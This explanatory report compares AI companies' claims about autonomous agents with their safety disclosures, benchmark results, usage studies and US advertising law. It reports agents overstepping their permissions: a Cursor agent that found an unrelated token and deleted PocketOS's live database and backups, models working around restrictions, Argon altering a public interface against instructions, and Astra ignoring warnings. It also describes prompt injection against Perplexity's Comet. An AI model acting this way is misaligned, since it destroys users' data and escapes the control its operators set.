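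The page includes some useful caveats. Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday work, and reports scores far from perfect, such as 51.4% on AutomationBench and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects.

Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts Anthropic's other main risk ratings but objects strongly to this one, given METR's estimate of an acceleration of 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. That estimate doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, since AI's share of the acceleration may be less than a doubling. But given a new, more capable model and a recent outside finding that its July models might already have crossed the threshold, Anthropic would need good evidence to rule out a crossing in November.

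In June, Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it treated the model as if it could. It has not been as cautious about automated research, where it has a similar doubt.

| Launch or product claim | Safety document | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2 can "run ambiguous engineering work for days" | The model has not crossed the threshold for automated research | Different measures |
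| It improves machine-learning results "without much pushing" | The same finding | Different measures, but the claim is relevant evidence |
| It "keeps itself honest on long runs" | In biology exercises, it showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" | Selective omission |
| It has "robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology" | Incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of alignment risk | Selective omission |

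The quotation about judgement comes from a part of the 5.2 card that Mowshowitz reproduces. In biology exercises, Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. The product page describes software and research runs in general, so the statements don't directly conflict. But an agent that checks whether a result reproduces can still be wrong about whether it matters, and a person who returns after three days may find that the agent verified its answer carefully but worked on the wrong question.

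The Anthropic product page doesn't mention the incidents. Its safety discussion covers misuse by customers, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and it refers readers to the system card for everything else. There are reasonable grounds for leaving the incidents out, since they involved earlier models and many happened in tests without the product's usual restrictions. But a company about to give an agent its passwords for several days needs to know that related models have worked around restrictions on real systems. The page could have covered this in one sentence with a link to the disclosures.

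### Can a model work for a week without being able to replace a researcher?

Anthropic can reasonably answer that its threshold doesn't depend on how long a model can work. To meet the first part, a model would have to replace everyone in Anthropic's research and engineering teams, including the people who decide which ideas are worth pursuing and notice when a result is too good to be true. A contractor might complete a week-long project independently from a good brief and still be unable to run the department that chose the project.

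The protein study fits this defence well. Choosing a binding site takes skill, but the goal was clear, the software already existed, and the model could repeat the same process for each of the 14 targets. In its June tests, by contrast, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritise the wrong information on an open-ended research task.

The genomics project is harder to reconcile with a model that is nowhere near doing research. Mythos 5 designed and trained a machine-learning model, the kind of work many Anthropic employees do, apparently working for over a week with little help. But this was one success, and Anthropic didn't say how many similar projects had failed, who chose the question or what the "high-level human input" was. It also hadn't yet published the results. The project is weak evidence of research judgement if a scientist redirected the work each morning,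 but much stronger evidence if the scientist only supplied the topic. In that case, Anthropic should have discussed it in the card's section on AI research, where it doesn't appear.

So the defence works for substitution but doesn't address acceleration, since a model could double the pace of research without being able to replace a single scientist. On acceleration, the launch claims are informative but incomplete. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had sped up "aspects of the drug design process" about tenfold. If those aspects made up 40% of the work and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04)). To double the overall speed, they would have to make up about 56% of the work. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's AI research, where Claude now writes most of the code. Whether the company has crossed its own threshold depends on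 how much of the remaining work AI has sped up, and most of the evidence on that is unpublished or redacted.

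## What do Google and other agent developers disclose?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough about their agents for critics to find the gaps. Google now does much the same for its best models. Most other companies that sell agents, particularly those that build on another developer's model, publish far less, and there is often no safety document to compare with their launch claims.

### What Google says Gemini 4 can do

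On September 30, 2026, Google gave its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to its own staff and to vetted cybersecurity organisations. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that Google designed it for long tasks and raised its output limit from 64,000 to 1 million tokens. Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering jobs, and 51.3% on AutomationBench, beating Claude Opus 5.5 on both. However, a score of 51.3% does little to justify letting an agent handle a company's business unsupervised.

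In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's general release on October 13. Three Google employees published the most informative claim about its autonomy the same day. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe an experiment on Google's Agent Development Kit, open-source software for building agents. They asked Argon to remove any noticeable delay that the kit adds to an agent, and on the second attempt the model "ran unattended for 11 hours overnight".

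The first attempt lasted about two hours. Argon found real bottlenecks, but it subtly altered a public data format despite an instruction in the prompt to keep the public interface unchanged. It ran only 216 of the kit's nearly 17,000 tests. Before the second attempt, the engineers gave Argon their team's written guidelines and turned on a mode in Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, that keeps the agent focused on its goal during long runs. They also told Argon to submit its changes for review and not to merge them.

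This time Argon ran all 16,892 tests, and near the end of the run it found and fixed a bug in its own work. In code review, the engineers rejected four of its six proposed optimisations and accepted two, which cut preparation time in long sessions by about 40% and software loading time by 21%.

The eleven hours therefore measure only how long the agent ran, and it had no permission to deploy its work. The post reports the four rejections and the problems with the first attempt, though a customer who read only the headline might expect to wake up to a finished job. OpenAI and Anthropic rarely said this much about failure in the launch posts compared earlier. The guidelines also seem to have mattered a great deal, so a firm without written code review guidelines may get results closer to those of the first attempt.

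Google's other claims are harder to check. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents a cheaper model as "built for reliable agentic workflows", which is a claim about success rates. *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026) promotes an interview on how autonomous agents are "transforming software engineering", a phrase too vague to test.

### What Google's safety report covers

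Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google assessed the model in each area against capability thresholds it calls critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness.

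Two of the Argon findings bear directly on autonomy. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The overnight run is consistent with both findings because Argon did part of the work, on software that people use to build AI agents, and engineers decided what to keep.

Google's other internal uses of Argon are relevant evidence, though they are also compatible with the first finding. Riley reports that thousands of employees use the model. Its agents are translating older code into the programming language Rust, in projects that include an operating system kernel of more than 800,000 lines, and have helped free over 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres. Large gains in engineering needn't speed up research much if people still have to choose the experiments.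 But "significant" is a less precise standard than Anthropic's doubling, so only a very bold launch claim could contradict Google's finding.

| Google's launch claim | Safety report | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argon "ran unattended for 11 hours overnight" | Humans remain involved in AI research | Different measures |
| Argon agents do large engineering jobs inside Google | AI research has not sped up significantly from end to end | Different measures, but the claim is relevant evidence |
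| Monitors can stop Argon if it exceeds what the user intended | Google assessed cheating and overreach in a separate part of the report | Different measures |

The third row matters most to customers, because they would fear overreach from an agent working overnight. Google has expanded this part of its reporting. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. In the Argon report, it devoted about 30 pages to loss of control and alignment.

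Google has also become quicker to publish safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google still had not published the model's safety report. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. With Argon, Google published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), two hours after announcing the general release.

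The limited release had begun 13 days earlier, however, and the full report is dated October. Argon's first outside users apparently started without the report, using a version of the model with the cyber guardrails removed. This delay is easier to defend than the one in 2025, because Google had vetted these users and was releasing the model in phases as a precaution. But they were also the customers who most needed to know how the model behaves with fewer restrictions.

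Readers can't tell from a report on a model how a particular agent behaves. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs on Google's computers and, according to PhoneArena's *Every Gemini update Google announced at I/O 2026* (2026), keeps working while its user is asleep. Google Cloud advertises Antigravity 2.0 for running several agents at once across "critical project phases". Spark and Antigravity each have their own permissions, memory and rules on when to ask the user. These differences matter because, according to OpenAI's appendix on dots, dots made more mistakes about permissions as their tasks accumulated, which a test of single tasks would have missed.

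### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, surveys the wider market as of the end of 2025. It selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be able to pursue a broad goal with little oversight, make at least three tool calls in a row without instructions for each, and take actions that affect the world. It also needed some evidence of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be on public sale, usable without programming skill and suitable for general work, which excluded tools that only write code.

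The researchers graded autonomy by the user's role, on a scale from L1 to L5.

| Level | What the user does | Example from the Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Directs the work and makes the decisions | Salesforce's tool for designing agents |
| L2 | Plans and works alongside the agent | Perplexity's ordinary search |
| L3 | Gives advice when the agent needs it | The agents that Salesforce customers deploy |
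| L4 | Approves important steps | ChatGPT Agent at its most autonomous |
| L5 | Watches | Perplexity's Deep Research |

The researchers based these grades on public documents and demonstrations and didn't test how the agents performed. An L5 grade indicates only how little the user can intervene while the agent runs, so an L5 agent may still fail most of its tasks.

The grades can also vary within one product. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4, so a user might not realise which request would lead it to act on a real website. Agents for businesses tended to have low grades during setup, when employees set their triggers and limits by hand, and higher grades once running, when they might respond to every new email without anyone taking part.

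For each of the 30 agents, the researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information, including risk evaluations, outside testing and known incidents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card that covered the agent as well as the model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper lists only two, ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini model, perhaps because it leaves out cards that are mainly about something else.

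Developers tended to disclose less about more autonomous kinds of agent. The share of information missing was 44% for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business agents. Autonomy may not be the reason, since many of the chat agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish more in general. Still, customers had the least information about some of the agents that were hardest for them to supervise.

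A developer with a missing entry may still have done testing. The researchers wrote "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that nothing existed. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% replied, but with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A company with good unpublished test results could easily have mentioned them, which makes the silence slightly more suspicious, though a busy company may have ignored an academic survey.

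The Index stops at December 31, 2025, the day before California's law on safety frameworks took effect. It therefore omits Spark, dots and the Argon report, and its counts aren't current. The law probably hasn't changed much for most of the companies in the Index, because it applies only to companies that develop very large models themselves.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The Index includes no agent sold under the Meta, xAI or Amazon name. It does include Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues count Microsoft among the companies with the most thorough safety reporting, and the company has a general policy, its Responsible AI Standard. But at the end of 2025, Copilot Studio wasn't one of the four agents with their own system cards, even though customers could use it to deploy agents that worked without human involvement.

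xAI makes its claim about agents inside the safety document. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) begins by crediting the model with "advanced reasoning and multi-agent capabilities" that lead to state-of-the-art performance. xAI then assesses misuse and loss of control, along with dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Automated AI research, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all assess, isn't among the dangerous abilities it lists. The claim and the assessment are compatible, but they measure different things. A result from a single agent also wouldn't settle how a group behaves, as OpenAI learned when its agents pooled their work against Hugging Face.

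A safety document can understate what a model can do, as one of Meta's did. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* reports that Meta tested a model's hacking ability so poorly that its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers used a better set-up. Meta correctly concluded that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests couldn't support that conclusion. If Meta had marketed the model as a strong hacker at launch, that claim would have been closer to the truth than its safety tests.

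The Index mentions Amazon only as a critic. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent on websites.

### Agents built on other companies' models

Most developers in the Index rely on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models and write their own harness. Cognition's Devin, for example, can run on Claude in Cognition's harness, and Cursor's code editor lets customers run agents on models from several developers. The Index excludes tools that only write code, so it includes neither product.

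Cognition's Silas Alberti was talking about Fable 5 running in his company's agent, Devin, when he said he would trust the model to run overnight. Anthropic tested the model in its own harnesses, and its system card doesn't describe Devin. Devin may be safer than the setups Anthropic tested if Cognition has added good checks, or more dangerous if it has broader permissions. The difference could be large, as it was when OpenAI added Auto-Review to GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that builds an agent can therefore cite the model's system card as background, but it needs its own tests to support a claim that customers can let the agent run unsupervised.

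Comet is the clearest case in the Index. The researchers graded it L4 to L5, the highest range they gave, because it runs without its user once started. They found no safety evaluation of the agent, no outside testing and no benchmark results. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to obey, but had not reported safety results for Comet itself. The company whose model Comet used may well have tested that model thoroughly, but those tests would not show whether Comet would pay a fraudulent invoice in a browser already logged in to the user's bank.

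Some companies leave decisions about safeguards to their customers. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI (in AgentKit) make safeguards optional. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but customers can set them to run automatically in the background. The model's developer may have tested the model, and HubSpot may have tested its tools, but only the business using the agent has seen the particular combination that answers its customers' emails.

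### Why silence is a different problem

If a developer discloses nothing about an agent's safety, a buyer can't tell whether it ran no tests, ran them and withheld the results, or relied on the model's system card without saying so. A contradiction between two of the developer's statements at least gives readers a reason to doubt one of them. It is also easier to fix, because the company can reword its launch post in an afternoon, while a company that has never tested its agent needs months of work before it has anything to disclose.

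Comparing documents also favours companies that disclose less. OpenAI reported that Astra ignored roughly one warning in five but left this result out of its launch post, which was a selective omission. If a rival's agent behaved the same way but the rival never ran the test, or never published the result, there would be no omission to find. The number of contradictions is therefore a poor way to rank developers.

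Critics concentrate on companies that publish safety information. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded more than ten tests of biological and chemical risks for Claude Opus 4, described over 16 pages, and none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, from the same period, criticises Anthropic's tests in detail and never mentions DeepSeek. The Midas Project's case against OpenAI likewise relied on OpenAI's own note about its ambiguous rule.

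But most of these complaints are about what a document leaves out. For instance, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 did generally better on one set of hacking tests than its predecessor, which had passed two of three. A critic reasonably asked for the actual result, and publishing it would have answered the objection. The Google engineers left critics little to expose because they described their four rejected proposals and told readers how much of the agent's work was unusable.

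Failing to publish safety information hurts a company most when it has promised to publish it, as Google found in 2025. The Index found no public documentation of a safety framework for ten of its 30 agents, so the developers of those agents may have had fewer public promises to break. But outsiders soon find flaws in popular products even when the developer discloses little. Perplexity published no safety results for Comet, and in 2025 security researchers found that the agent could be made to follow commands hidden in web pages and that specially made links could extract data from the services its users had connected.

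## Which account do outside tests and real use support?

Outside tests and records of everyday work suggest that the best agents can finish some very long tasks. They also fail often enough, sometimes on short tasks, that a person still has to check their work. Whether a launch claim misleads buyers depends largely on which of these facts it leaves out.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents complete long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks and 12 models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it lacks reliable times. An agent then attempts each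 task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR next fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a person. If it takes a person *t* hours, the agent's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*). The 50% horizon is *h*, because the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* ÷ 4^(1/*b*). If *h* were 12 hours and *b* were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on three-hour tasks.

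A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so one with a five-hour horizon might work for only an hour. A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who reruns a failed job may therefore get another failure.

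### What METR has found

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also depended on the choice of statistical method. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

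Outside analysts have found other problems with the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The evidence that agents are improving quickly is much stronger than the evidence for any particular time horizon.

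On November 20, METR published results from a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

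The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and a computer can check code more easily than the choice of a research question. Designing a good evaluation is harder than most office work, but these failures are a reason to be careful with Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can "run ambiguous engineering work for days".

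METR acknowledges that even its longer software tasks are tidier than most jobs. The tasks come with clear instructions and don't require an agent to deal with colleagues or know a company's history. METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans resemble the times of a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project might need much less time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a day's work for an experienced employee.

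### Paid projects and office work

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on projects from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. A typical project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI. The agent does the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with a professional's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

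UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reports that the best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The top rate had risen to 16.1% by July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*), and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This more than sixteenfold increase in 13 months strongly supports developers' claims of rapid progress. But a business that gave Fable 5.2 ten projects like those in the test should expect only about four results of professional quality, and it would have to identify those four without a professional's version to compare them with.

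The index counts near misses as failures, so it may understate how useful an agent is to someone willing to finish the work. It also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. The automation rate also counts all failures equally, although an ugly animation does a client far less harm than a payment to the wrong supplier.

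Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own organisation, with less precise instructions. The models got about as much background as a new employee would, one attempt per task and no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best but that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading models were good at coding and data analysis, but weaker at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newer models didn't meet the standard for an employee either. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, but METR found the same weakness in judgement.

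### How agents do on their developers' own work

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI also studied its researchers' requests to agents over the preceding six months, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This figure is approximate because an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones.

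Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents in newer OpenAI data completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A single success rate for "research" or "coding" would hide this difference.

On these figures, agents inside OpenAI succeed about 50% of the time on tasks lasting a few hours, while METR's tests suggest that Astra does so on tasks lasting about a week. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger if customers want an 80% success rate. Naam extrapolates a task length of 26.7 hours at that rate from benchmark scores, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal figures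 of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

Those ratios exaggerate the problem if employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If a fifth of requests at every task length were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80%. Naam also compares the companies' records with an extrapolation rather than a direct METR measurement. But customers make unclear and impossible requests too, so internal records may still predict their experience better than a benchmark.

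Naam takes Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the model that ran unattended for 11 hours. The nine-minute and 11-hour figures measure different things, but a customer who heard only about the 11 hours would have a very different idea of how much checking to do.

### How closely people supervise agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of its programming agent, Claude Code, and of other companies' software that uses Claude. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. In early January only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, though that threshold had nearly doubled in three months.

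The data show that long unattended runs were rare among ordinary users at the start of the year. They can't refute Anthropic's June claims about a week of research, because they predate Fable 5 and a short run may just mean that the agent finished quickly.

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users, most commonly to supply missing technical context or correct something. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but it only works if somebody is watching, so the study offers little support for leaving an agent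 alone overnight.

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. In other companies' software, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of Claude's actions, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers did. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a long run, so even at a rate of 0.8%, or one in 125, it could take more than one irreversible action.

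More requests for approval don't necessarily make an agent safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Auto mode is meant to be a safer alternative to switching off the requests. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant clicking, but notes that it would not have prevented the harmful action in 11% of cases.

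### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Tom's Hardware covered his account in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

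The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details didn't match. According to bubbles.town, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token, a digital key that gives software access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but it could also be used to delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, so deleting the volume erased them too.

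Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup and that its customers lost access to reservations and other records. Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage.

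METR gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours. The model's skill made the accident more likely, because a weaker agent might not have found the token or worked out how to use it. PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by limiting the token to managing domains, Railway by requiring confirmation, and Cursor by blocking destructive commands in its harness. A better model might also have stopped and asked, but a company shouldn't have to rely on an agent's good judgement to keep its only recent backups.

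Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, along with an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". The accident took nine seconds, which shows why customers can learn so little about an agent's risk from how long it runs. The case doesn't establish how often such accidents happen, or that Anthropic's tests of the model were wrong.

### Which account fits better?

| Property | Launch claims | Safety documents |
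| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time | Fit the evidence for selected runs | Fit |
| Task completion | Fit for well-defined work, but not for "everything" | Mostly fit, but may understate ability |
| Reliability | Often give too favourable an impression | Fit better |
| Staying within permission | Broad promises of trust don't fit | Fit better, but only for the setups tested |

Launch posts are right that agents can work for many hours, and the safety documents don't contradict this. The posts mislead about running time mainly when they present an unusual run as what a customer should expect.

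The launch claims about task completion are best supported for work with a clear goal and answers that are easy to check. Claims that agents can handle "everything" or "nearly anything" go well beyond the evidence from Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's conclusion that its models couldn't replace its researchers fits the failures of judgement in METR's tests.

Safety documents give a better picture of reliability than launch posts because they include failure rates and examples that launch posts often omit. As calculated earlier, an agent with a long 50% horizon can still be dependable only on short tasks, and records from real work suggest that this happens.

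The evidence on whether agents stay within their permissions also supports the safety documents, which warn that agents sometimes work around restrictions. PocketOS's experience and incidents in the developers' own tests confirm this. But the documents cover only the setups that the developers tested.

Safety documents may be too cautious about what agents can do. Anthropic concluded from its own study that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have its research done by AI systems alone than by the best human team without AI. Naam expects much slower progress, based on agents' failures on real tasks.

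Agents could fail at many tasks and still greatly speed up research, because a laboratory can run many at once and keep only the good results. A small firm with one agent doing its accounts doesn't have that option. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. A customer would call an agent with a 5% chance of completing a cyberattack useless, but an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). A developer therefore can't use an agent's unreliability at ordinary work as evidence that it is safe.

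## Would the US Federal Trade Commission treat an autonomy claim as deceptive?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against advertising that is likely to mislead buyers, even if the advertiser meant no harm. It would probably not treat most of the launch claims compared so far as deceptive, because they are either vague praise or true accounts of one successful run. Specific promises about what an agent does while its user is away are most at risk, especially if the developer's system card reports that the agent sometimes does something else.

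### How the FTC decides whether a claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC still uses the test for deception that it set out in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). Under this test, a company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim actually misled anyone.

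The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives. If reasonable buyers could understand the claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A buyer who reads that an "autonomous" agent works alone for days might reasonably conclude that it usually finishes such jobs correctly, not just that it keeps running. A developer whose launch post and system card use different measures could therefore have misled buyers even if the two documents don't contradict each other.

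The FTC also accepts that a company may leave out facts that buyers would find useful. An omission is deceptive if the rest of the message misleads people without the missing fact.

Businesses count as consumers here, and several of the FTC's AI cases involved small firms or schools. When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A bank's security team might be expected to look up a system card before buying an agent, but the owner of a bicycle shop who sees an advertisement for dots probably wouldn't know that system cards exist.

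The materiality of an autonomy claim would rarely be in dispute, because the FTC presumes that explicit claims and information about a product's purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost are material. How much supervision an agent needs affects at least three of those four.

A developer would probably reply that it disclosed the agent's weaknesses in the system card. This would help somewhat, because the FTC asks whether buyers could have found the missing information elsewhere. But the agency also warns that fine print may not be enough, and that accurate text may not correct a false headline because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026) cites a 2026 case in which a federal appeals court ruled against Corpay, which sells fuel cards to businesses, partly because it hadn't adequately disclosed that a fuel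 discount was not guaranteed.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a similar approach for AI companies that secretly slant their models' answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that a disclaimer would have to be prominent enough to change what the user would otherwise believe, and that burying it in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The proposal isn't about autonomy and creates no new legal duties, but it suggests that the FTC is unlikely to accept a disclaimer on page 90 of a separate technical report. OpenAI's disclosure of its follow-up prompts to GPT-5.3-Codex would be much more likely to satisfy the agency, because it was in the same sentence as the claim.

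### Which launch phrases are factual claims?

The FTC generally doesn't act on puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, or on honest opinions if buyers understand their source and limits. It can act on an opinion if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it misrepresents its basis, or if a listener would reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

The table shows how the FTC might classify some of the phrases from earlier sections.

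| Launch claim | Likely category | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dots are "built to handle everything" (OpenAI) | Puffery | No reasonable buyer expects an agent to do literally everything |
| Agents are "transforming software engineering" (Google) | Puffery | No test could show it to be false |
| OpenAI has reached AGI (Greg Brockman) | Opinion | Brockman called it a personal belief and left the definition open |
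| Fable 5 is the first Claude model to trust overnight (Silas Alberti) | Opinion | It is one customer's judgement, though buyers may assume that good results support it |
| Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (OpenAI) | Puffery or fact | It is a vague boast, but test results accompany it |
| Codex can do "nearly anything" professionals do on a computer (OpenAI) | Puffery or fact | "Nearly" is vague, but a buyer could try a list of ordinary office tasks |
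| Argon "ran unattended for 11 hours overnight" (Google) | Testable fact | Google's records would settle it |
| Fable 5.2 can "run ambiguous engineering work for days" (Anthropic) | Testable fact | Anthropic says its own testing showed this |
| Astra "waits for your input on consequential decisions" (OpenAI) | Testable fact | It describes what the product does in a particular situation |

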